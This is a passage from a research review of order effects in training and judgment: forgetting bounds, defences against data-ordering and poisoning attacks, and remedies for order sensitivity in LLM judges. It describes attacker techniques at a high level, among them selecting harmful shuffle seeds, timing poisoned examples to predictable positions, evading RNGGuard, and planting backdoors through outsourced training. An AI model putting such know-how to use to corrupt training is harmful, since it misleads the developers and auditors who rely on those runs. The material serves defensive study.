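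Repeating tasks limits forgetting. For a learner with *d* parameters that cycles through *T* tasks for *k* steps in total, Evron and colleagues' bound on forgetting is proportional to *T*² times the smaller of 1/√*k* and *d*/*k*. Random order removes the factor of *T*². In 2025 Evron and colleagues proved that forgetting under random orders shrinks at least as fast as 1/*k*<sup>1/4</sup>, however many parameters the model has. A similar bound holds even if each task appears only once, so shuffling prevents catastrophic forgetting if there are enough tasks. The bound is weak, since ten thousand tasks reduce it only tenfold. Later that year Ran Levinstein and colleagues improved the rate to about 1/*k* by adding a penalty that keeps each update small.

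All these results require a linear model and a single solution that fits every task. If two tasks conflict, a learner that fits the second perfectly no longer fits the first.

### What a regret bound promises

Research on *online learning* makes the strongest assumption about the opponent, who can choose the content of the sequence as well as its order. In each round, the learner makes a prediction, suffers a loss and updates. Its *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single setting of the parameters, chosen with hindsight. For convex losses, gradient descent with a suitable step size guarantees that after *T* rounds

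$$\text{regret} \le D\,G\,\sqrt{T}$$

where *D* is the width of the allowed range of parameters and *G* is the largest possible gradient. Average regret per round therefore falls towards zero against any sequence. The total loss of the best fixed setting is the same in every order, so this also limits how much total loss a reordering can cause.

A regret bound covers a learner's performance during the run, which is what matters for a spam filter that keeps learning as it works. It guarantees little about the learner's final state. Suppose a learner starts at 0.5, moves a tenth of the way towards each signal, and receives 500 ones followed by 500 zeros. With half the squared error as the loss, its total loss is about 3.3, compared with 125 for always predicting 0.5. This is excellent by the standard of regret, but the learner ends almost certain of 0 although the evidence is evenly balanced.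 Averaging the parameters over the whole run can turn a regret bound into a guarantee about a single model, but the usual proof assumes that the examples arrive in random order.

### Guarantees for deep networks and language models

Mishchenko and colleagues' result for non-convex losses comes closest to covering SGD on deep networks. It shows that, for any fixed order, the gradient of the average loss becomes small at some point in training. It requires losses whose gradients change smoothly, which rules out networks with ReLU units. It also requires a step size of at most 1/(√8 *nL*), where *n* is the number of batches and *L* limits how fast the gradients can change. With 500 batches and *L* = 1, that is about 0.0007. Even then, a small gradient only means that the loss is nearly flat at that point. A network whose units have all died can also have a gradient near zero while doing no better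 than guessing.

A literature search found no theorem that limits how much a hostile data order can reduce the test accuracy of a deep network trained with ordinary SGD, or change the behaviour of a language model trained that way. Full-batch training would protect both, but language models often see most of their text only once, so a full-batch run processing the same amount of text would make only one update. The exact guarantees against reordering a prompt come from architectures designed so that its order does not affect the output.

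## How can a training run be protected against a chosen order?

Protecting a training run means controlling or checking the order of the examples as well as checking that each one is genuine, because the second check alone won't reveal an ordering attack. The right method depends on who might interfere. A company may fear malicious code in its own data pipeline, while a customer or regulator may distrust the company that does the training.

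### Trying many seeds

A fixed random seed makes the order reproducible, so anyone can rerun the shuffle and confirm that the training program used that order. But the check doesn't show how the seed was chosen.

Suppose an attacker ranks all the orders a generator can produce by how much harm they do, and wants one from the worst 0.1%. Each new seed has a 0.999 chance of missing that group. If the attacker tries *k* seeds and the target group makes up a share *q* of all orders, the chance of at least one hit is

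$$1-(1-q)^k \approx 1-e^{-kq}$$

With *q* = 0.001 and *k* = 1,000 seeds, this chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. It is 10% with 100 seeds and 95% with 3,000.

To find out what each seed does, the attacker has to train a copy of the network with it. This takes too much computing for a large model but may be practical for a small one. Ganesh and colleagues found that the last epoch largely determines how fair a network is, so an attacker could start from one trained network and run only a final epoch with each seed. Testing a thousand seeds would then take about as much computing as ten training runs of 100 epochs.

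Choosing a seed is still much weaker than choosing an order freely. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, while the number of ways to arrange 50,000 images has more than 213,000 digits. The last section's learner, which moves a thousandth of the way towards each signal, ended at 0.62 instead of 0.5 when all 500 ones came last. An attacker who chose the best of 1,000 random seeds could move it only to about 0.51, and the best of all 4.3 billion would move it to about 0.52. Choosing a seed is therefore dangerous mainly where small shifts matter, as they can for fairness.

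### Committing to the data before drawing the order

The remedy is to fix the data first, then take the seed from a source that nobody controls. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built this into ZkAudit, a system that lets a company prove how it trained a model without revealing the data or the model's parameters.

ZkAudit relies on two cryptographic tools. A *commitment* is a published fingerprint that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so the company can't substitute different data later. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces an outsider that the company did a calculation correctly, without showing the private numbers that went into it. The procedure has four steps:

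1. The company commits to each training example and publishes the commitments in alphabetical order, which leaves it no choice about their arrangement.
2. It draws the training order using random bits from a public, timestamped source.
3. It trains the network in that order and produces proofs that it calculated each update correctly from the committed examples.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final model.

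If the random bits came before the commitments, the company could adjust its data until the resulting order suited it. Even if the commitments came first, a company that disliked the order could abandon the run, make new commitments and draw new random bits. Auditors should therefore ask about abandoned commitments as well as finished runs.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also describe a version that needs no public source of random bits. It takes them from a *Merkle root*, a single fingerprint calculated from all the commitments. This seems weaker against seed selection, because the company can privately change one pixel in one image and recalculate the root as often as it likes, getting a new order each time.

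The proofs take much longer to make than to check. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, to prove a training step for one image on a small image network, and about 10 milliseconds to verify it. At the highest precision, proving a single pass through their 15,557 skin images would take one machine about 59 days and cost roughly $1,800 in rented computing. Training in the restricted arithmetic that the proofs require lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets. The researchers left language models to future work.

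ZkAudit doesn't stop data poisoning. A company that commits to poisoned examples can train on them as the procedure requires, and every proof will be valid. A random order may even help the poisoner, because spreading out the poisoned examples worked best in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. ZkAudit also reveals the network's architecture, though not its parameters.

### When the trainer supplies part of the seed

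Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a much cheaper check for trainers who might lie about what data they used. The trainer gives a trusted verifier the data, the code and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. The seed for the starting parameters and the data order comes from the data itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_n) \circ r\big)$$

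Here *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. The training examples are *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>n</sub>, and ∘ means joining the fingerprints end to end. Changing a single bit of one example produces a completely different order, so a trainer who invents a false dataset afterwards can't order its examples so that training produces the finished model.

The last ingredient, *r*, is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, so that they can run several experiments on the same data. This also allows seed selection, because a dishonest trainer can try 1,000 values of *r* and report only the one they liked. Taking *r* from a public source after the trainer has published the fingerprints would prevent this.

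The verifier can check that training followed the order because a model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. For each stretch between two checkpoints, the verifier samples examples that the trainer should have used there and measures how much more the model improved on them than on data held out of training. If the claimed order is false, about half of these examples should improve by more than the median for the whole training set, and the chance that 70 out of 100 would do so is about 1 in 25,000. With a sample of 1% of the data, this test and a related one for missing examples take about 1.3% as much computation as training.

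The check shows only which stretch between checkpoints an example belongs to. Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, so a trainer could have sorted the examples by difficulty within each stretch and still passed. Retraining a stretch in the claimed order could expose this, but a verifier can usually retrain only a few. It makes sense to include the stretches that most influence the final model, and which ones those are depends on the learning-rate schedule. The memorisation signal also seems to weaken near the end of training as the learning rate falls.

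Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply zero-knowledge proofs to language models. They reduce the computation needed by proving updates only to small added sets of parameters and leaving the rest of the model fixed. The trainer commits to the data, the starting model and the training settings. In public mode, the trainer also publishes the seed, so anyone can reconstruct the batches. In private mode, the batches stay hidden, and the trainer proves only that they came from the committed data and met any limits on its composition.

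They report about 17 seconds of proving per training step in their faster standard setting, or 47 hours for 10,000 steps, and less than 0.2 seconds to verify the final proof. Private mode adds about 6% to the proving time. But their list of threats doesn't include a trainer who tries many seeds, and private mode would make such a search harder to notice because outsiders never see the order. A public seed drawn after the commitments would help, as it would with the scheme of Choi and colleagues.

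### Securing the random numbers

An attacker may also exploit the software that generates the shuffles. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveyed how popular machine-learning frameworks produce random numbers and found little consistency.

- PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system's store of unpredictable data, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the system time, which an attacker may be able to guess.
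- Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default.
- The TensorFlow version of Keras draws its seed from only a billion values.
- JAX requires the user to supply a seed.

None of the frameworks appeared to put its generators through a full set of statistical tests.

If the shuffling seed is predictable, an outsider may be able to exploit the training order without choosing it. Someone who contributes examples to a dataset and knows their positions in the file could calculate when each one will be used in training. They could then put poisoned examples in the positions that the shuffle sends to the most influential part of training.

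Prabhu and colleagues built a tool called RNGGuard to secure these functions. It first analyses a framework's source code to find everything that depends on its basic random functions, including the one that shuffles lists. The user then loads RNGGuard at the start of the training program, before the framework, and it replaces the insecure functions in memory. In *static* mode, if a call doesn't specify a generator, RNGGuard supplies one with a seed from the operating system. In *dynamic* mode, it runs statistical tests on the random numbers during training and warns the user if they deviate from the expected distribution.

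They measured the overhead on one epoch of CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet.

| Setting | Without RNGGuard | Static mode | Dynamic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15 seconds | 22 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Training with added noise for privacy | 55 seconds | about 64 seconds | 108 to 571 seconds |

The fastest dynamic version in the second row tests only every tenth sequence of random numbers and lets training continue in the meantime.

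RNGGuard would probably override a seed that a malicious code change sets for the whole program. As described, however, it adds a generator only to calls that lack one, so an attacker might evade it by passing a seeded generator directly to the shuffle. It also protects only the random numbers, not what the program does with them, so the 2021 attack could still sort the examples by loss after a perfectly random shuffle.

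Statistical tests can miss a tampered generator too. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) changed one bit in every 64 that a generator produced. The altered generator passed the tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, but it distorted a procedure for certifying a model's robustness by a factor of up to 81. An order that someone selects from 1,000 random shuffles is even harder to detect with such tests, because an untampered generator produced it.

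### Shuffling late and checking the batches

The easiest protection is to shuffle the individual examples in trusted code immediately before training, and to form new batches from them every epoch. The order in which someone arranged the files on disk or the pages in a web crawl then has no effect. In LeDoux's addition experiment, reshuffling every epoch prevented the damage from sorting.

The shuffle has to cover the whole dataset. Programs that read very large datasets often shuffle only within a *buffer*, a limited number of examples held in memory. Suppose a million images arrive sorted into ten equal classes and the buffer holds 10,000. Most of the time, the buffer will contain only one class, so the batches drawn from it will too.

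If an attacker might interfere after the shuffle, the training program can check what actually reaches the network. A tally of how often each example appears would catch the 2021 backdoors, which rely on replacement. An attack that only regroups the examples would pass this check, but it leaves other traces:

- **Class counts.** With ten equally common classes, a random batch of 100 has about ten examples of each, typically give or take three. A batch with only one class is impossible to miss.
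- **Average loss.** If losses follow a bell curve, the average for a batch taken from the hardest tenth of the examples is about 17 times as far from normal as the typical variation between random batches.
- **Spread of losses.** The oscillating orders pair the easiest examples with the hardest, so a batch's average loss can look normal. The spread within the batch is then much too wide at one end of the epoch and too narrow at the other.

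If an attacker reorders whole batches, each batch still looks ordinary, so the program would also have to check for trends from one batch to the next. The attacker could try to stay just below each threshold, though this would limit the damage. None of these checks would expose a carefully selected seed.

A company that trusts its training machine but not the rest of its pipeline can use a simpler check. It fixes the dataset, draws a public seed, and calculates the order in which the examples should arrive. The training machine then logs a fingerprint of each example as it arrives and compares the log with the expected order. This takes very little computing, since the company doesn't have to prove the training calculations to anyone. It should detect every kind of reordering, as long as the attacker can't alter the log or the comparison.

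### Repeating part of the work elsewhere

A customer who pays a cloud provider to train a model can't inspect the provider's machines. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, propose giving some stretches of the training to several providers, all starting from the same checkpoint. Honest providers should return models that behave similarly, so a model with a planted backdoor should stand out.

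In 15 sets of experiments with eight honest and eight malicious servers, the method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly and labeled one honest server as malicious. It assumes that the malicious servers neither cooperate nor plant the same backdoor, and its standard statistical test needed at least six honest servers to work well.

If the customer rechecks a share *p* of the run on *n* servers, the chance of rechecking any given step is *p*, and the extra training costs *p*(*n* − 1) times as much as the original run. With eight servers, rechecking a fifth of the run adds 140% to the training cost. An attacker who interferes repeatedly is easier to catch. Suppose a run has 45 stretches and the attacker interferes in ten of them. A customer who rechecks nine stretches at random has a 92% chance of rechecking at least one of those ten.

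Jia and colleagues argue that an update from reordered batches would also stand out from updates on random batches. This is plausible for heavily sorted data, but they tested only attacks that altered the examples. The honest servers in their tests used different random seeds, so their models varied somewhat. A server could therefore select a harmful seed and return a model that an honest server could have produced by chance. The customer could prevent this by specifying the exact order of the batches. Honest servers should then return almost identical models, which would make any reordering easier to detect.

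Random scheduling helps when several untrusted trainers take turns on the same model. Suppose ten trainers each move a model halfway towards the result they want. The last trainer has a weight of one half in the final model, while a trainer with a random turn has an average weight of about one tenth. A malicious trainer still has a one in ten chance of getting the last turn, so a random schedule lowers their average influence but not their maximum. Giving a trusted trainer the final turn would halve that maximum. Hiding the length of the run may also help. Jia and colleagues point out that without this information, a server can't easily save its backdoor for the end of training.

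### Which attacker each measure stops

A literature search found no study that tested any of these defences against a working data-ordering attack. The last column of the table gives the closest evidence.

| Measure | Attacker it should stop | Attacker who could get past it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit with public randomness | A trainer who departs from the drawn order | One who poisons the data or keeps restarting | Security argument |
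| Seed calculated from the data | A trainer who forges a training record | One who tries many values of *r* | Argument for reordering, experiments on other forgeries |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | A trainer who departs from the declared procedure | One who selects the seed | Tests with altered settings and forbidden data |
| RNGGuard | Someone who exploits a weak random generator | One who reorders the data after the shuffle | Test with tampered starting parameters |
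| Full shuffle just before training | Someone who controls storage or collection | One who controls the shuffle | LeDoux's small experiment |
| Tally and batch checks | Someone who repeats, omits or sorts examples | One who selects the seed | In principle only |
| Log compared with a public order | Someone who reorders data in the pipeline | One who controls the training machine | In principle only |
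| Replicated training | A dishonest minority of providers | Providers who cooperate, or one who selects a seed | Tests with altered data |
| Random scheduling | A trainer who wants a particular turn | One who controls many of the turns | In principle only |

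## How can people and language models be made less sensitive to order?

The surest way to stop order from affecting a judgment is to make the judgment in every possible order and average the results. If a model gives answer *a* the probability *p*(*a* | π) when it reads *n* items in order π, the average is

$$\bar{p}(a) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} p(a \mid \pi)$$

The sum covers all *n*! orders, so starting from a different order rearranges the terms without changing the total. The drawback is the number of runs, which rises from 6 for three items to 3,628,800 for ten.

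### Sampling a few orders

Averaging over a few random orders takes much less computation than averaging over all of them, and still prevents the sender from controlling the order. If the system shuffles the items even once, using a seed the sender can't predict, every order is equally likely regardless of the order the sender chose.

Averaging a model's probabilities over random orders still leaves some variation due to chance. If the model's probability for an answer has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across orders, an average over 4 random orders has a standard deviation of 6 points, and an average over 16 has one of 3. A sender who can submit the same items repeatedly could keep the most favorable result, so the system should store its first answer and reuse it.

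Another shortcut is to rotate the items so that each one appears once in every position. For three options, the rotations are ABC, BCA and CAB. This cancels a simple preference for one position, but the starting order can still matter, because rotating ACB produces the other three orders. Sorting the items alphabetically takes only one run and gives the same answer whatever order the sender supplies. But a sender who also writes the items could word them so that sorting puts them in a favoured position.

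### Two options, and what a tie hides

With two options, averaging over all orders means running the model twice, with the options swapped the second time. The typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested return probabilities, which are easy to average. If a model gives option A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, so A is chosen.

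If the judge returns only a verdict, it picks A in one order and B in the other. Scoring that as a tie loses the information that A was ahead. It also helps whoever has B, the slightly worse option, because B gets half a win instead of a loss.

A graded verdict keeps some of this information. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). It treats each score as the judge's preference for an answer, *q*, plus its preference for the first position, *b*. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of *q* but not of *b*, so

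$$q = \frac{v_{\text{forward}} - v_{\text{reversed}}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_{\text{forward}} + v_{\text{reversed}}}{2}$$

If an answer gets +2 when it comes first, and its rival gets +1 when the rival comes first, then *q* is 0.5 and *b* is 1.5. The judge strongly favours the first position but still slightly prefers this answer. The method relies on equal steps on the scale, and it can go wrong near the ends, where a judge can't express a stronger preference.

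Scoring contradictions as ties can waste many judgments. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges contradicted themselves on 25% to 76% of 1,120 pairs. The ties may also provide little information about the answers. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), judges compared each pair in both orders under two prompts. A Gemma model chose the same position all four times in 232 of its 240 clear-cut ties.

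### What each method costs

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* compares eight remedies on a decision model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows some of these remedies. Accuracy is the average over seven datasets. The loss is the gap between average accuracy and the share of questions the model answers correctly in every order tested. The times are for questions with 151 options.

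| Method | Average accuracy | Loss in the worst case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 41 ms |
| Average over 2 random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 points | 81 ms |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points | 268 ms |
| Shortlist, then average over rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 2,768 ms |
| Read each option without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 170 ms |
| Tree attention, no retraining | 66.8% | 0 | 44 ms |
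| Tree attention, with training | 67.9% | 0 | 44 ms |

When the options are put in random orders, the remaining loss comes from chance, so a sender can't exploit it by rearranging them. Reading each option without the question removes the effect of order completely but works badly for questions such as "which of these is *not* a mammal?"

Two less demanding remedies hardly helped. Estimating how much the model favours each position and correcting for it raised the loss to 12.5 points. Such a correction removes a preference that is the same for every question, but this model's sensitivity mostly varied from question to question. Four epochs of training on the same questions in new orders reduced the loss only to 9.5 points.

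### Removing order inside the model

Tree attention belongs to a family of methods that make a transformer read the options in parallel. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, call their version *set-based prompting*. It makes two changes:

- **Positions.** Every option starts at the same position number. If the question takes up positions 1 to 6, each option starts at 7.
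- **Attention.** The words in an option can draw on the question and on earlier words in the same option, but not on other options.

Text after the options can draw on all of them, so the model can still compare them before it answers. McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that rearranging the options can't change the output.

Both changes, giving the options the same position numbers and stopping them from attending to each other, are necessary. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) gives an example in which someone calls one city great and another awful. If the two statements share position numbers but can attend to each other, swapping "great" and "awful" leaves the same words at the same positions, so the model's output is the same whichever city the person likes. Removing position numbers would be worse, because the model would also lose the order of words within each option. In the paper's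 tests, a small model without position numbers scored 32% on school science questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%.

Set-based prompting needs no training and slightly less computation than usual, but its effect on accuracy varies. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran several models on a broad knowledge test with all 24 orders of the four options. With the method, the Llama 2 models scored at least as well as they did with a typical order, while Llama 3 scored about as badly as it did with its worst order. Accuracy probably suffers because the models never saw parallel text in training. Brown and McIlroy (2025) report in *Order Independence With Finetuning* that fine-tuning on such text improves accuracy.

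Egressy and Stühmer also trained their models. On the science questions, the ordinary version of a two-billion-parameter model averaged 56% and answered 27% of the questions correctly regardless of order. The order-independent version scored 65% whatever the order, compared with about 60% for a majority vote over the ordinary model's answers in every order. They had to run it at higher numerical precision than usual, because computers round sums slightly differently when the terms come in a different order. They tested only multiple-choice questions.

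*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that lets documents attend to each other in both directions. While the model processes one document, PINE treats that document as the last and arranges the others before it by relevance, with the most relevant nearest. The relevance scores come from the text alone, so the supplied order has no influence.

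PINE needs no training. With Llama 3 70B as a judge, it raised accuracy on comparisons of reasoning from 79% to 88%, but only from 76% to 77% on the whole benchmark. It took about twice as long as normal with two answers and eight times as long with 20 documents. With 20 documents, accuracy was also 2 points below the average without PINE. *RoToR* (2025), a successor that sorts documents alphabetically by default, took 43% less time than PINE with 30 documents and lost less accuracy as the number of documents grew.

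A model that gives the same wrong answer in every order is still insensitive to order. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model's answers agree across orders and how often they are all correct.

### Training against the worst order

*PEARL* describes a way to train a language model on the example orders it handles worst, without changing its architecture. A small second network rearranges the worked examples in a prompt to raise the language model's loss, and the language model then learns from that arrangement. The two networks alternate, and the developer discards the small one after training.

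| Llama 3 8B | Average score | Score in the worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Two examples, ordinary training | 57.3 | 49.4 |
| Two examples, PEARL | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| Four examples, ordinary training | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Four examples, PEARL | 63.1 | 39.6 |

PEARL adds no computation when the model runs, and it also works when the model writes free text. But it guarantees nothing, and with four examples a sender who finds the worst order can still lower the score by more than 23 points. Such a sender can also use the small network to find damaging orders. Trying every order turned up one that at least halved the score on more than half the prompts in one task and more than 80% in another, and the network came close to that without an exhaustive search.

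### When order carries meaning

All these methods require someone to decide which parts of a prompt have no natural order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) lists answer options, separate facts, logical premises and candidate solutions as cases where order shouldn't matter. Order matters in stories and proofs. Swapping "she apologised" and "he shouted" changes what happened in a quarrel, and a line of a proof that begins "therefore" depends on the line before it.

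Reading items in parallel can also lose connections between them. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) points out that when a model reads options in sequence, its representation of each one can draw on those before it. An option such as "both of the above" refers to the options before it, so it has no clear meaning once the options have no order.

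Sometimes the writer can put the information that the order conveyed into the items themselves. If a later report corrects an earlier one, a date on each report preserves the chronology after shuffling. Numbering answer options is riskier. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues put numbers back on the options, accuracy rose, but the numbers gave the model an order again, so the method no longer guaranteed that order would not affect the answer.

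### Remedies for people that experiments have tested

Asking people for one judgment at the end is the most promising of the tested remedies, though the evidence is mixed. Qiao and Lagnado found no clear order effect when people judged whole sets of evidence, but in some other legal experiments, later evidence still had more influence when people gave a single final judgment. The remedy also controls only when people state a belief, and a juror may privately form one much earlier.

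Showing all the evidence together doesn't reliably remove the effect of order. Schreiner and colleagues' participants and some of Sarnoff's card players still gave extra weight to the latest item when they could see everything. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the items one at a time and then lost sight of them, so showing everything together may still help somewhat.

In Anderson's trait experiments, primacy disappeared when the experimenter asked people to recall the items, but this might do little against recency. Practice with feedback did not remove recency in the aircraft task.

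### Remedies that are only recommended

The statistician Andrew Gelman proposed the *time-reversal heuristic*, in which readers of research imagine that the studies had appeared in the opposite order and consider whether they would reach the same conclusion. He also co-wrote *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?*, which reports an experiment in which 298 researchers and 365 students read about a treatment for panic attacks that worked in a study of 40 people and failed in a study of 200. He had expected the study they read first to influence them more, but the one they read last did.

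Putting the failed study last lowered trust in the treatment by about one standard deviation among researchers and slightly less among students. The paper recommends the heuristic, which could in principle correct an error in either direction. But nobody in the experiment used it, so its benefit is unproven. The analysis also excluded 18 people who had guessed that the study was about order, so the results don't show whether being aware of the problem helps.

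The heuristic is a mental version of running a model twice with the options swapped, except that a person remembers their first answer. A committee can avoid this problem by giving half its members the evidence in one order and half in the other, then averaging their judgments before they discuss it. The order may still sway each member, but the two effects will roughly cancel.

Rotating the names on ballots works the same way. Suppose a candidate would get 48% of the vote in a two-way race without any order effect, and being listed first adds 4 points. The candidate gets 52% and wins if listed first on every ballot, but if listed first on only half, gets 52% on those and 44% on the rest, which averages 48%. A single lottery for first place gives both candidates an equal chance of being listed first, but the winner of the lottery still gets the full 4 points. Neither method makes individual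 voters less sensitive to order.

### Who speaks last in court

Courts can't average over orders, because each jury hears a case once. Qiao and Lagnado note that English criminal procedure lets the defendant make final representations before the verdict. In the United States, the prosecution usually argues first, the defence responds, and the prosecution then rebuts.

If jurors show recency, the English order favours the defence and the US order favours the prosecution. A juror who starts with a 0.5 belief in guilt and moves halfway towards each speaker's position ends at 0.38 under the English order and 0.69 under the US one. Primacy would not help the US defendant much, since the prosecution also speaks first. If the juror instead moves 1/2, 1/4 and then 1/8 of the way towards successive speakers, belief in guilt ends at 0.56 in England and 0.62 in the United States. Part of the gap between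 the countries comes from the prosecution's extra speech in the US, which would also sway a juror who averaged all the speeches.

These figures illustrate only the direction of the effect. Qiao and Lagnado varied the order of the evidence but did not test closing speeches, and real jurors give their verdict only after everyone has spoken. If some order effect is unavoidable, the choice of rule depends on which mistake is worse. People who think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one have a reason to let the defence speak last.
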